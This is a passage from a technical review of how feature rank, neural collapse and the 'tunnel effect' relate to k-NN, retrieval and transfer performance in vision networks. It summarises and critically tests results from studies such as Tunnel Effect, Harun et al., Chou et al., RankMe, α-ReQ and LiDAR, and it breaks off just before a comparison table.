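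In the first four residual blocks, 10-NN accuracy rose with the number of components up to about 100, then fell significantly. The nearest-mean classifier levelled off at about the same point, while the linear classifier kept improving up to the full width of the layer. The weak directions in these blocks therefore carry class information that a linear classifier can use, but they mostly act as noise for 10-NN.

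This is good evidence that keeping fewer directions can help k-NN, because the network did not change. It does not test the effect of dropping only the last 1% of variance, since the first 100 components of an early layer probably account for much less than 99%.

The results were different in the third of ResNet-18's four larger blocks, where Andriushchenko and colleagues measured transfer. In both of its residual blocks, all three classifiers reached the full network's accuracy within the first ten components and then stayed level. Harley and colleagues interpret this as a sign that neural collapse has already reached the middle of the network. For CIFAR-10 classes at this depth, k-NN accuracy seems not to depend on whether the features use ten directions or several thousand.

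Separating the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 may take more components, so the same truncation still needs to be tested on the transfer dataset. If low rank itself improves transfer, truncating the features of an ordinarily trained network to the rank of a SAM network's features should reproduce SAM's gain.

The distance argument suggests that lower rank would not by itself improve k-NN transfer. In the ASAM sweep, the network with the lowest test error had a threshold rank only 7% below that of the ordinarily trained network. Removing 7% of the ordinary network's components would probably remove only a fraction of a percent of the variance, which would hardly change the average distance. A difference in k-NN accuracy between two such networks more likely reflects what their high-variance directions represent.

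### k-NN accuracy across many models

In a recent test, Arputharaj and colleagues computed several measures, including rank, on the final-layer features of 260 image models, among them ResNets and vision transformers. To measure k-NN accuracy, they classified each test image by its single nearest neighbour in the training set. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and k-NN accuracy. Places-365 consists of photographs of scenes and EuroSAT of satellite images.

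| Dataset | Entropy rank | Entropy rank ÷ number of features | Stable rank | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.50 | −0.55 |
| ImageNet | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.67 |
| Food-101 | 0.47 | −0.06 | 0.58 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.31 | −0.26 | 0.60 | −0.69 |
| Places-365 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.54 | −0.21 |
| EuroSAT | 0.56 | −0.22 | 0.03 | −0.25 |

A higher entropy rank goes with better k-NN accuracy on all six datasets, the opposite of what we would expect if low rank made features transfer better. But the relation weakens and sometimes reverses when the rank is divided by the number of features, so much of it may arise because models with wider layers have both a higher rank and better accuracy. Arputharaj and colleagues suspect that the entropy rank rises with any extra spread, whether or not it is useful. The ImageNet row is weak evidence about transfer,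 because most of the models had trained on ImageNet.

These correlations compare different models at the last layer, while Andriushchenko and colleagues varied one training setting in their SAM experiment and looked at a middle layer. The two results therefore do not directly contradict each other, but the correlations rule out a general rule that lower-rank models transfer better under k-NN.

There is also a theoretical case for spreading variance evenly. *LeJEPA* (2025) compares feature distributions that have the same total variance. For a least-squares probe, the uncertainty in the fitted weight along a direction is proportional to $1/\lambda_i$, so the total uncertainty is proportional to

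$\sum_i \frac{1}{\lambda_i}$

The inverse variances of two directions sum to 0.4 if both variances are 5, and to 1.11 if the variances are 9 and 1. For a version of k-NN that averages over all neighbours within a fixed radius, the paper derives that a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction uniquely minimises the bias.

The least-squares result sums the uncertainty over all directions, including those a task does not need. If the labels depend only on the strong directions, uncertainty about the weak ones matters much less, and k-NN may do better without them, as it did in Harley and colleagues' early blocks.

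### Shorter vectors for retrieval

Low rank is more clearly useful in retrieval, where a system stores a vector for every item and searches for the ones closest to a query. When the vectors have low rank, the system can store each one's coordinates on a few principal components instead of the full vector.

The extra storage saved by SAM varies widely between layers and models. At the last block of ViT-B/16, the full vectors for a billion images take about 3.1 terabytes at four bytes per number. Keeping 99% of the variance reduces this to about 2.7 terabytes with standard training and 2.5 with SAM. Three quarters of the way through ViT-L/16, where SAM lowered the rank most, it nearly halves the storage.

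The shortened vectors can also speed up an exact search. Dropping components never increases a distance, so the system can skip computing the full distance to any item whose shortened distance exceeds the full distance to the best match so far.

The number of components needed to hold 99% of the variance is a poor guide to how short the vectors can be. In the last three blocks of their ResNet-18, Harley and colleagues needed only two or three components, holding between 20% and 40% of the variance, to reach 90% of the best accuracy. A developer can choose the length more directly by shortening the vectors in steps and checking how often the search still returns the right items.

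The MS-COCO networks are the best example of lower rank without worse retrieval, because SAM reduced both the rank and the error at the layer used for matching. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that this goes against the common view that low rank harms contrastive learning, and suggest that the remaining dimensions were still expressive enough. However, each search covered a batch of only 128 pairs. A search through millions of images has to distinguish many more near-duplicates, and may depend on weaker directions that these small searches did not test.

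## Does compression in late layers harm transfer?

In image classifiers trained on small images with few classes, networks with compressed late layers usually transfer worse. The late-layer features vary mainly along a few directions, and a linear probe for new classes works better on an earlier layer. The effect weakens as the training data becomes more varied, and many networks trained on the full ImageNet barely show it. Among separately trained networks, those whose features vary in more directions within each class tend to transfer better, but this within-class measure differs from the rank of the whole feature matrix.

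### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, attached a linear probe to every layer of fully connected networks (MLPs), VGG networks (plain stacks of convolutional layers) and ResNets. In each network, probe accuracy on the training task levelled off before the last layer. They call the layers up to that point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. The table gives the layer at which the probe first reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. CINIC-10 has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, but contains more images.

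| Network | Number of layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 13 | 4 | not reported | not reported |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 20 | 29 | 17 |

In VGG-19, the tunnel covers the same layers under a stricter 98% criterion, so its boundary is sharp. In ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, the stricter criterion moves the start of the tunnel from layer 20 to layer 29, so the split into two parts is less clear.

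Masarczyk and colleagues also measured the numerical rank of each layer, counting the covariance eigenvalues above one thousandth of the largest. Because these eigenvalues are variances, the count leaves out every direction whose standard deviation is less than about 3% of the largest. In the MLP and VGG-19, the numerical rank fell through the tunnel to roughly the number of classes. In ResNet-34 it stayed higher and spiked at layer 29, near the end of the network's second-to-last stage. Within the tunnel of VGG-19, each class contracted towards its centre while the centres moved apart, much as in neural collapse but spread over many layers. The rank of the deeper layers collapsed within the first 75 training updates.

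*The Tunnel Effect* tested transfer by training networks on CIFAR-10 and fitting probes for ten classes of CIFAR-100 at every layer. In most experiments, the last layer before the tunnel (the later layers that compress the representation) gave the best probe, and accuracy then declined along with the numerical rank. A developer who takes features from the penultimate layer, as is usual, would therefore get worse features for transfer than those from several layers earlier.

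The number of training classes matters too. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-100 and probed with CIFAR-10, networks trained on more classes had shorter tunnels, and their transfer accuracy dropped at a later layer. Most of the shifts were small. Going from 30% of the classes to all of them, with the same number of updates, moved the start of the tunnel on CIFAR-100 from layer 8 to 9 in VGG-19 and from 30 to 31 in ResNet-34. In ResNet-34 on CINIC-10, it moved from 9 to 17. More classes also meant more images. They argue that the number of images is unimportant because the tunnel in VGG-19 starts at the same layer on CIFAR-10 and the larger CINIC-10, but in ResNet-34 it starts at different layers on the two datasets.

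### Is the low rank responsible?

Rank and transfer accuracy both fall with depth inside the tunnel, but any other quantity that changes steadily with depth would also correlate with transfer accuracy. This correlation across layers is therefore weak evidence that low rank causes poor transfer.

A low rank does not prevent a linear classifier from separating ten new classes. Nine directions are enough, and sometimes two are, since a straight line can separate any one of ten points on a circle from the other nine. The problem must be which directions the network keeps, since training on CIFAR-10 does not require it to keep those that distinguish types of trees.

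Masarczyk and colleagues came closer to isolating the late layers. They trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes, then on the other five, and then fitted a new linear classifier for the original five. The classifier reached 74.4% accuracy on the extractor's output, but only 56.1% when the features first passed through the tunnel layers saved after the original task. The tunnel had discarded information that the extractor still held, or at least had made it harder for a linear classifier to use.

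### What weakens the effect

The tunnel study used only images of 32 by 32 pixels and at most 100 classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how far the study's results hold in other conditions. They trained 64 networks, 52 on ImageNet-100 (100 of ImageNet's classes), eight on CIFAR-100 and four on CIFAR-10. For each network, they fitted linear probes to every layer on the training task and eight other datasets, for a total of 8,604 probes.

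They also changed the definition of the tunnel. In one network, the probe for the training task reached 95% of its final accuracy at layer 14, but accuracy on new datasets had been falling since layer 9. Harun and colleagues therefore measure the effect by the share of transfer accuracy that a network retains at its penultimate layer:

$r = 100 \times \frac{a_p}{a_m}$

where $a_p$ is the probe accuracy on a new dataset at the penultimate layer and $a_m$ is the highest probe accuracy at any layer. Averaged over the eight datasets, 39 of the 64 networks retained less than 80%, which they call a strong tunnel. Another 13 retained 80–90%, eight retained 90–95%, and four retained at least 95%, which they count as having practically no tunnel.

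Several changes to the training data weakened the effect:

- Random cropping and mirroring raised the average share retained from 64.3% to 78.4%, over 256 paired comparisons.
- More classes greatly reduced the effect even when the training set stayed at 10,000 images. With 100 classes, raising the number of images per class from 100 to 700 changed little, so the number of classes seems to matter much more than the number of images.
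- Training on images of 224 by 224 pixels instead of 32 by 32 also helped on average, though the effect on the share retained was small.

Greater depth had the opposite effect. An 11-layer version of VGG retained 89.2% on average, and a 17-layer version 69.4%. Some of the other comparisons are harder to interpret. For example, Harun and colleagues tested the effect of the first filter's size by comparing a ResNet-18 with a VGG network, which differ in many other ways.

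The table gives averages over the eight new datasets for networks trained on ImageNet-100. VGGm-17 is a 17-layer VGG, and ViT-Tiny is a small vision transformer. The share retained compares the late layers with the best layer, so it can be high even in a network that transfers poorly at every layer.

| Network | Image size | Cropping and mirroring | Share retained | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
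| VGGm-17 | 32 | no | 46% | 22.4% |
| VGGm-17 | 224 | no | 64% | 34.9% |
| VGGm-17 | 32 | yes | 66% | 36.0% |
| VGGm-17 | 224 | yes | 89% | 51.9% |
| ViT-Tiny | 32 | no | 95% | 32.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | 224 | no | 64% | 32.0% |

For VGGm-17, larger and more varied training images improved both figures. For ViT-Tiny trained without cropping and mirroring, larger images made the tunnel much stronger but barely changed the accuracy. The transformer trained on small images has almost no tunnel, yet it transfers worse than the VGG network that retains 66%.

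The tunnel effect nearly vanished at ImageNet scale. Harun and colleagues probed eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 classes. They found a weak tunnel in the two ResNet-50s and none in most of the others, which were vision transformers and ConvNeXts (a modern convolutional design). Their revised hypothesis is that the extractor lengthens as the training data becomes more diverse, and takes up the whole network when the data is diverse enough.

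They also repeated the two-task experiment with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, and got the opposite result. Recovering the original task worked better with the tunnel layers than without them (51.4% against 45.6% on small images, and 57.2% against 52.5% on large ones), so the late layers contained something useful in this harder task.

Even a large pretrained network can lose transfer accuracy in its last layers when the new data differs enough from its pretraining data. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) compared linear probes throughout pretrained vision transformers and attributed the decline in the final layers to this gap. When the gap was large, the best features came from inside the fully connected part of intermediate blocks. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) likewise found that the best layer to probe moves earlier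 as the gap grows. These results need not conflict with those of Harun and colleagues on ImageNet networks, because their average over eight datasets could hide a decline on the least familiar ones.

### Weakening the collapse on purpose

If collapse in late layers causes poor transfer, a training method that weakens the collapse should improve it. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, split a network into an encoder, which supplies features for new tasks, and a projector of two further layers, which feeds the classifier. Three changes were meant to keep the encoder's features spread out and confine the collapse to the projector:

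1. A penalty on the encoder pushes each example away from its nearest neighbour in the batch.
2. The projector's weights stay fixed at an arrangement that encourages collapse.
3. Group normalisation, which rescales features within each image, replaces batch normalisation, which rescales them using the other images in the batch.

Collapse is measured here by the ratio of within-class to between-class variance, so a low ratio means strong collapse. In VGG17 trained on ImageNet-100, the ratio fell from 2.18 at the encoder to 0.39 at the projector, while the average probe error on eight new datasets rose from 41.9% to 66.4%. This again compares layers, whereas the next table compares the encoder with the same architecture under ordinary training.

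| Network | Collapse ratio, ordinary | Collapse ratio, encoder | Transfer error, ordinary | Transfer error, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 49.5% | 41.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.11 | 1.76 | 49.4% | 47.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 2.47 | 5.77 | 52.7% | 52.6% |

The ratio rose in all three networks, but transfer improved much only in VGG17. In ViT-Tiny the ratio more than doubled and the transfer error hardly changed. Even the improvement in VGG17 depended on the kind of normalisation. With batch normalisation and the other changes, its transfer error was 52.0%, worse than with ordinary training. Group normalisation weakens the collapse, but it may also help transfer in other ways, for example by removing the network's dependence on statistics of the training images. Harun and colleagues report that adding the encoder penalty to an otherwise identical VGG17 raised the rank of the encoder's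 features and improved transfer, which is more direct evidence that compression harms transfer.

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, changed the compression in the other direction. A classifier computes a score $e_k$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$p_k = \frac{\exp(e_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j/T)}$

The temperature T is usually 1. Raising it has the same effect as shrinking all the scores, so at the start of training every class gets nearly the same probability. To reduce its error, the network has to make the scores much larger, which it does mainly by aligning the strongest direction of each layer's weights with the strongest direction of the features entering it. The gains then multiply across layers, so a direction that doubles at each of eight layers grows 256-fold, while one that grows by 20% per layer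 grows only about fourfold. A few directions come to dominate, and the numerical rank falls. The collapse also sustains itself, because the gradient for a layer's weights cannot have a higher rank than the features entering that layer.

The table compares ordinary training with training from small initial scores. The rank is measured on the class scores, so it cannot exceed the number of classes. Transfer loss is the relative drop in probe accuracy on new data from the best layer to the final layer.

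| Training data and network | Rank, ordinary | Rank, small scores | Transfer loss, ordinary | Transfer loss, small scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 9 | 9 | 29% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 99 | 72 | 16% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-19 | 73 | 45 | 58% | 53% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 99 | 27 | 5% | 50% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), ResNet-50 | 947 | 128 | 5% | 22% |

With ordinary training, the ImageNet ResNet-50 loses only 5%, in line with the weak tunnels that Harun and colleagues found at this scale. But small initial scores raise the loss to 22% on the same data, so a large and varied training set does not rule out a tunnel. Rank did not always track transfer loss in the table. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the rank of the scores stayed at 9 while the transfer loss nearly doubled, and in VGG-19 the rank fell by more than a third while the loss shrank slightly. Masarczyk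 and colleagues attribute the VGG-19 result to its naturally small initial scores, which leave the network collapsed even with ordinary training.

In both 2025 studies, compression made images of unfamiliar classes easier to detect. When familiar classes form tight clusters, an image outside them stands out. A developer who needs both detection and transfer may therefore want features from two different layers, which is the reason for the encoder and projector.

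### Comparing networks instead of layers

Most of this evidence compares layers of a single network. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, point out that choosing between networks is a different problem, and that the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose network A has a rank of 5,000 at a middle layer and 10 at the last, with transfer accuracies of 60% and 40%. Network B has ranks of 4,700 and 9, with accuracies of 63% and 42%. The higher-rank layer transfers better within each network, but the lower-rank network transfers better at both layers. The SAM experiments may fit this pattern, since SAM lowered the rank of a middle layer whose features did better under k-NN.

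Chou and colleagues trained five kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For each kind and each of two optimisers (SGD and AdamW), they tried four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and scored between 88% and 95% on the test images, but their probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 varied widely. The researchers then looked for a measure that would predict these differences using only the penultimate layer's outputs on CIFAR-10 images.

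Their main candidate is an effective dimension for each class. They treat the features of a class as a solid shape, the smallest convex body that contains them, and project the shapes of two classes onto randomly chosen subspaces. The critical dimension $N_{\mathrm{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary still separates the shapes at least half the time. For P classes, it splits into three parts:

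$N_{\mathrm{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})}$

D is the effective dimension of the class shapes, and R is their radius relative to the distance of their centres from the origin. The utility, $\Psi$, is lower when a network compresses classes without making them easier to separate. With two classes, R = 1 and $\Psi$ = 0.9, reducing D from 10 to 5 reduces the critical dimension from about 11 to about 6. A low D therefore makes the training classes easier to separate, but it turned out to predict worse transfer to new classes.

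The table gives the correlation of four measures with CIFAR-100 probe accuracy, from Chou and colleagues' ICLR poster. They computed the numerical rank and participation ratio separately for each class, then averaged over classes.

| Network and optimiser | Test accuracy | Numerical rank | Participation ratio | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
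| ResNet-18, AdamW | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| VGG-19, SGD | −0.96 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| VGG-19, AdamW | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet, SGD | −0.89 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| MobileNet, AdamW | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNet-B0, SGD | −0.53 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNet-B0, AdamW | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| DenseNet-121, SGD | −0.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| DenseNet-121, AdamW | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

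Test accuracy is a poor guide to transfer. Among VGG-19 networks trained with SGD, those that did best on CIFAR-10 transferred worst. Effective dimension had a correlation with transfer of at least 0.62 in all 16 settings that Chou and colleagues tried, including other network sizes and probes on ImageNet classes. Numerical rank did well in most settings but was weak for VGG-19 with SGD. The participation ratio's correlation was only about 0.2 for VGG-19 and EfficientNet-B0 with AdamW, so the paper overstates the case when it calls this measure a strong predictor across all architectures.

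The collapse ratio shows how much the kind of comparison matters. Across the layers of one VGG17, Harun and colleagues found a correlation of −0.60 between the degree of collapse and transfer performance. Across the networks in the 16 settings, the correlation between the ratio and transfer accuracy ranged from −0.50 to 0.89. (A positive value means that less collapsed networks transfer better.)

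### Dimension within a class and rank of the whole matrix

The tunnel study measured the rank of a whole layer across all classes, while Chou and colleagues measured dimension within each class. The two measures can give different results. Suppose two networks classify ten classes, and in both, differences between the class means account for 98% of the variance, spread equally over nine directions. In network A, every class varies along the same two further directions, which share the remaining 2% equally. In network B, every class varies along the same 40 further directions, which also share the remaining 2% equally.

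| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio, whole matrix | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Threshold rank at 99%, whole matrix | 10 | 29 |
| Participation ratio within each class | 2 | 40 |

The participation ratio of the whole matrix is nearly identical for the two networks, although members of the same class differ in many more ways in network B. A new task may need that variation, which the training labels did not reward. If a network maps all trucks to the same point, its features cannot be used to tell a fire engine from a dump truck.

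Chou and colleagues took numerical rank from the tunnel study, but they applied the cut-off to each class separately and used images from the training task. By their account, the earlier studies related transfer to the rank of features computed from the new data. The weak result for numerical rank in VGG-19 is therefore not a direct test of the tunnel study's measure.

### Choosing between two sets of ImageNet weights

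The idea was tested on 20 architectures for which the PyTorch library offers both older (v1) and newer (v2) ImageNet weights. The newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues fitted linear probes on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. Their rule predicts that one set of weights will transfer better if both its effective dimension and its utility are higher by more than the measurement error, and otherwise makes no prediction.

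RegNet X 1.6GF, a convolutional network, clearly fits the rule. Its newer weights raise ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lower the effective dimension from 11.4 to 9.2. Probe accuracy falls from 54.0% to 40.5% on cars and from 40.4% to 23.0% on aircraft.

Overall the rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), against 37% for choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy. The 37% seems to cover all 20 architectures, though. On the same 126 comparisons, choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right in only 40 (32%). The paper's text mentions predictions for 15 architectures, but its results table lists 14, which matches 126 comparisons on nine datasets. The conference poster adds a fifteenth, a ResNeXt on which the rule was right in five of nine cases, which would bring the total to 97 of 135 (72%).

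The rule looks less impressive when compared with always choosing the older weights, which would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The rule made that same choice for 13 of the 14 architectures, so its whole advantage comes from the remaining one, a WideResNet, for which it correctly favoured the newer weights. Eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets, so the comparisons are far from independent. The newer weights often come from training recipes with stronger augmentation and regularisation, which may lower both the effective dimension and the transfer accuracy without one causing the other.

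The rule also did poorly on the largest vision transformer, ViT-H/14, where it was right on only one of nine datasets. Effective dimension is not clearly the best measure, either. The other measures that Chou and colleagues tried, alone or in pairs, including the numerical rank, the participation ratio and the collapse ratio, were right in 62–76% of cases.

### Where within-class dimension is no guide

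The relation between late-layer compression and transfer applies to new classes. When Chou and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10 images with added noise or altered brightness, ordinary test accuracy was usually the best predictor of performance. These corrupted images have the same labels as in training, so a network loses little by discarding variation within a class.

The relation also holds only for networks that have learned something. An untrained network has a very high within-class dimension and poor features, because it spreads its inputs out without regard to what they depict. Chou and colleagues therefore restrict their claim to trained networks with similar accuracy on the original task. In a collection that includes badly trained networks, the one with the highest dimension could be among the worst.

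All these differences concern frozen features. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned every layer on the flower and car datasets, the older and newer ImageNet weights reached similar accuracy, although the older ones sometimes learned faster at first. Compression in the late layers therefore matters most when those layers cannot be retrained.

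## Does rank predict how well self-supervised models transfer?

Among self-supervised networks trained with the same method, those with higher effective rank usually transfer better. Choosing training settings by rank can give results within half a point of those from choosing with labels. The relation is weaker between networks trained with different methods, and it can fail within a single training run, where rank sometimes rises while the network loses information. Two newer scores, α-ReQ and LiDAR, address some weaknesses of rank, but independent tests have found conditions in which they also fail.

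### Two views and a projector

Many self-supervised networks learn by matching two altered copies, or views, of each image. Garrido and colleagues, for example, crop every image at random, mirror half of them and shift the colours of 80%. Giving every image the same vector would match the views perfectly, so each method needs something to prevent complete collapse. SimCLR pushes apart the views of different images in a batch. For view i with partner i⁺, its loss is

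$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii^+}/T)}{\exp(s_{ii^+}/T) + \sum_{j \ne i}\exp(s_{ij}/T)}$

where s is the cosine similarity of two vectors, T is a temperature and the sum runs over views of other images. VICReg instead penalises features that have little variance or are correlated with each other. DINO trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself.

These safeguards keep the points distinct but do not stop dimensional collapse, which *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* attributes to two causes. If a feature varies more between altered copies of an image than between different images, the loss pushes the network to ignore it. Stacked layers of weights also bias training towards low-rank solutions, as in the linear networks of Huh and colleagues.

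Most methods place a projector between the encoder and the loss, like the one in Harun and colleagues' supervised networks, and discard it after training. Later tasks use the encoder's outputs, called representations, while the projector's outputs are usually called embeddings. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* compares SimCLR encoders trained on ImageNet-100 with and without a projector. The variance of the encoder's output fell much more sharply from the strongest directions to the weakest when there was no projector. The paper argues that rank falls mainly in the last layer before the loss, so with a projector most of the drop happens in a part of the network that is later discarded. Penalising the weights of that last layer alone raised SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet-100 by more than 1%, which supports the argument.

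Researchers can measure rank before or after the projector. The loss acts on the embeddings that come out of the projector, so collapse shows most clearly there. But later tasks use the representations that go into it, and public collections of models usually contain only the encoder. Arputharaj and colleagues therefore measured rank at the encoder's output.

### RankMe

RankMe, the score of Garrido and colleagues, is the entropy rank of the embeddings with a small constant added to the share of each singular value:

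$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j} + \epsilon$

The constant, typically 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers, keeps the logarithm finite when a singular value is zero. It would raise the score by only about 0.3% even if nearly all of 2,048 singular values were zero. Garrido and colleagues compute the score from 25,600 images, but found that 10,000 already give more than 95% of the final value for SimCLR and VICReg.

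They tested the score on 110 networks with a ResNet-50 encoder, trained with SimCLR, VICReg, two variants of VICReg, and DINO. Within each method they varied the learning rate, the weight decay, and settings that directly affect rank, such as the temperature or the loss weights. They fitted linear probes on ImageNet and ten other datasets. For a given method, networks with higher-rank embeddings generally had more accurate representations, on ImageNet and on the other datasets. The rank of the embeddings on ImageNet correlated above 0.99 with their rank on other datasets, so a developer can measure it on the training images without images from the later task.

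To choose a setting, the developer takes the value with the highest RankMe, or the first to reach the maximum if several tie. The table gives ImageNet probe accuracy for networks chosen this way, by accuracy on labelled ImageNet images, and by α-ReQ, which the next part explains.

| Method and setting varied | Chosen with labels | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by α-ReQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, covariance weight | 68.2% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
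| VICReg, weight on similarity of views | 68.2% | 67.9% | 67.5% |
| VICReg, learning rate | 68.6% | 68.2% | 59.5% |
| VICReg, weight decay | 68.0% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| SimCLR, temperature | 68.5% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| SimCLR, learning rate | 68.5% | 68.0% | 68.1% |
| SimCLR, weight decay | 68.3% | 68.3% | 32.3% |
| DINO, teacher temperature | 72.3% | 72.2% | 71.7% |
| DINO, student temperature | 72.4% | 72.4% | 66.2% |

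Choosing networks by RankMe instead of by labels loses 0.4 points on average and 1.4 at worst. The average loss over all 11 datasets is also about 0.4 points. α-ReQ loses 6.5 points on ImageNet, but more than half of that comes from one network's 32.3% in the table. That figure may be an error, because the same network is within two points of the label-chosen one on each of the other datasets.

Garrido and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet with a k-NN classifier and found curves similar to those for linear probes. This matters because their theoretical argument for high rank covers only linear classifiers. But they also trained the networks on ImageNet, so the k-NN result is not evidence about transfer.

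They also compared RankMe with a count of singular values above a small cut-off, similar to PyTorch's default, and found a correlation of 0.99 across their networks. In the reinforcement learning agents that Moalla and colleagues studied, the two kinds of measure often disagreed. The measures may agree better here because many of the embeddings have a clear gap between the singular values of the directions in use and those of the collapsed ones.

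Garrido and colleagues describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. A few of their networks had full-rank embeddings and poor accuracy. On StanfordCars, a dataset of car models, the highest-rank VICReg network was not the best. Choosing VICReg's covariance weight by RankMe gave 51.1% accuracy there, against 55.7% for the network chosen with ImageNet labels. StanfordCars has fewer classes than ImageNet, and they argue that extra rank stops helping a linear classifier once it exceeds the number of classes. StanfordCars also overlaps little with ImageNet, and the rank of embeddings on it followed their ImageNet rank less closely than on the other datasets.

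They also restrict RankMe to comparing runs of the same method. A SimCLR network may have much lower-rank embeddings than a VICReg network yet classify just as well, because the loss function affects both the rank and the quality of the features.

### α-ReQ

RankMe favours the highest possible value, whereas Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues propose an intermediate target in *α-ReQ*. They use the power law that Ghosh and colleagues had studied, in which a larger exponent α means that the eigenvalues shrink faster. They estimate α by plotting the eigenvalues in order on logarithmic axes and fitting a straight line, whose slope is −α. They expect the best representations to have an exponent near 1, as recordings from the visual cortex of mice and macaques do.

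Their theory gives a reason to avoid both extremes. For a linear model trained by gradient descent on N examples, the time to fit the data grows as

$T = O(N^{\alpha})$

With 10,000 examples, raising α from 1 to 1.5 multiplies this estimate by 100, because the weakest directions learn very slowly. Lowering α puts a larger share of the variance into weak directions, which raises the upper bound on the test error. An exponent near 1 is a compromise between slow learning and a loose bound, but the exact value of 1 comes from an earlier result about infinitely many dimensions, not from the theorems.

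The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues report a correlation of −0.92 between α and probe accuracy on STL10, a set of object photographs. They give the same figure for layers with α above 1 and layers with α below 1, although their theory predicts opposite signs for the two groups. The correlations also combine layers of different depths from nine networks. Accuracy rose with depth, so depth alone may explain the correlations, as it might in the tunnel study. In a more useful test, they varied the settings of Barlow Twins, a method that penalises correlated features, on CIFAR-10 and STL10. α tracked accuracy over a wide range of settings, but the training loss did not. On ImageNet, estimating α took 4 minutes, while training a linear probe took 58.

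Garrido and colleagues found that accuracy did not tend to peak near α = 1 in their networks. When they computed α on the embeddings, accuracy tended to improve as α fell towards 0, where variance is equal in all directions and RankMe is at its maximum. Collapsed embeddings also departed from a power law, so the fitted slope described them poorly. Arputharaj and colleagues add that the slope depends on which eigenvalues the line is fitted to. Among their networks with α below 1, those with α closer to 1 were less accurate on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places-365, the opposite of the prediction.

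Agrawal and colleagues, like Garrido and colleagues, call their condition necessary but not sufficient, and they give a thought experiment that applies to both scores. Suppose a network has an ideal spectrum, and its feature vectors are shuffled among the images, so that a photograph of a dog receives the vector of a truck. The features no longer carry information about the images, but the feature matrix has the same rows in a different order, so every eigenvalue is unchanged and no score computed from the eigenvalues alone can detect the shuffle.

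### LiDAR

Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAR*, raise a related objection. A network can stretch or shrink any direction with a single linear layer, which changes the spectrum without adding or removing information. Methods that penalise collapse may encourage the network to fill directions with arbitrary variation. LiDAR therefore uses the alterations to decide which directions count:

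1. Take n images and make q altered versions of each, in the same way as in training.
2. Average the embeddings of each image's versions. The covariance of these n averages is the between-image covariance, $\Sigma_b$.
3. Measure how the versions of an image scatter around their average. The covariance of this scatter, plus a small constant on the diagonal, is the within-image covariance, $\Sigma_w$.
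4. Divide one by the other, in the matrix sense, and take the entropy rank of the eigenvalues:

$\Sigma_{\mathrm{LiDAR}} = \Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$

This is linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating classes, with each image treated as a class of its own.

Suppose an embedding has four uncorrelated directions, each with a total variance of 1. In two of them, 0.9 of the variance lies between images and 0.1 within them. In the other two, 0.01 lies between images and 0.99 within them, so these directions mostly record the random alterations. The entropy rank of the embeddings is 4. The LiDAR eigenvalues are 9, 9, 0.01 and 0.01, and their entropy rank is 2.0. If the network made the noisy directions a hundred times stronger, both covariances would grow in proportion in those directions, and LiDAR would stay the same apart from the effect of the small constant.

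Thilak and colleagues tested LiDAR partly on I-JEPA and data2vec, which hide parts of an input and predict the hidden parts' representations instead of their pixels. Both methods train a "student" network to learn from a "teacher", a slowly updated copy of the student. The table compares LiDAR with RankMe and with a variant that computes RankMe on altered images. Where a score can use either network's features, the table uses the student's. Kendall's tau measures how well each score's ranking of all the trained networks agrees with their ranking by ImageNet probe accuracy. The other columns give the points of accuracy lost by choosing the highest-scoring network instead of the most accurate one.

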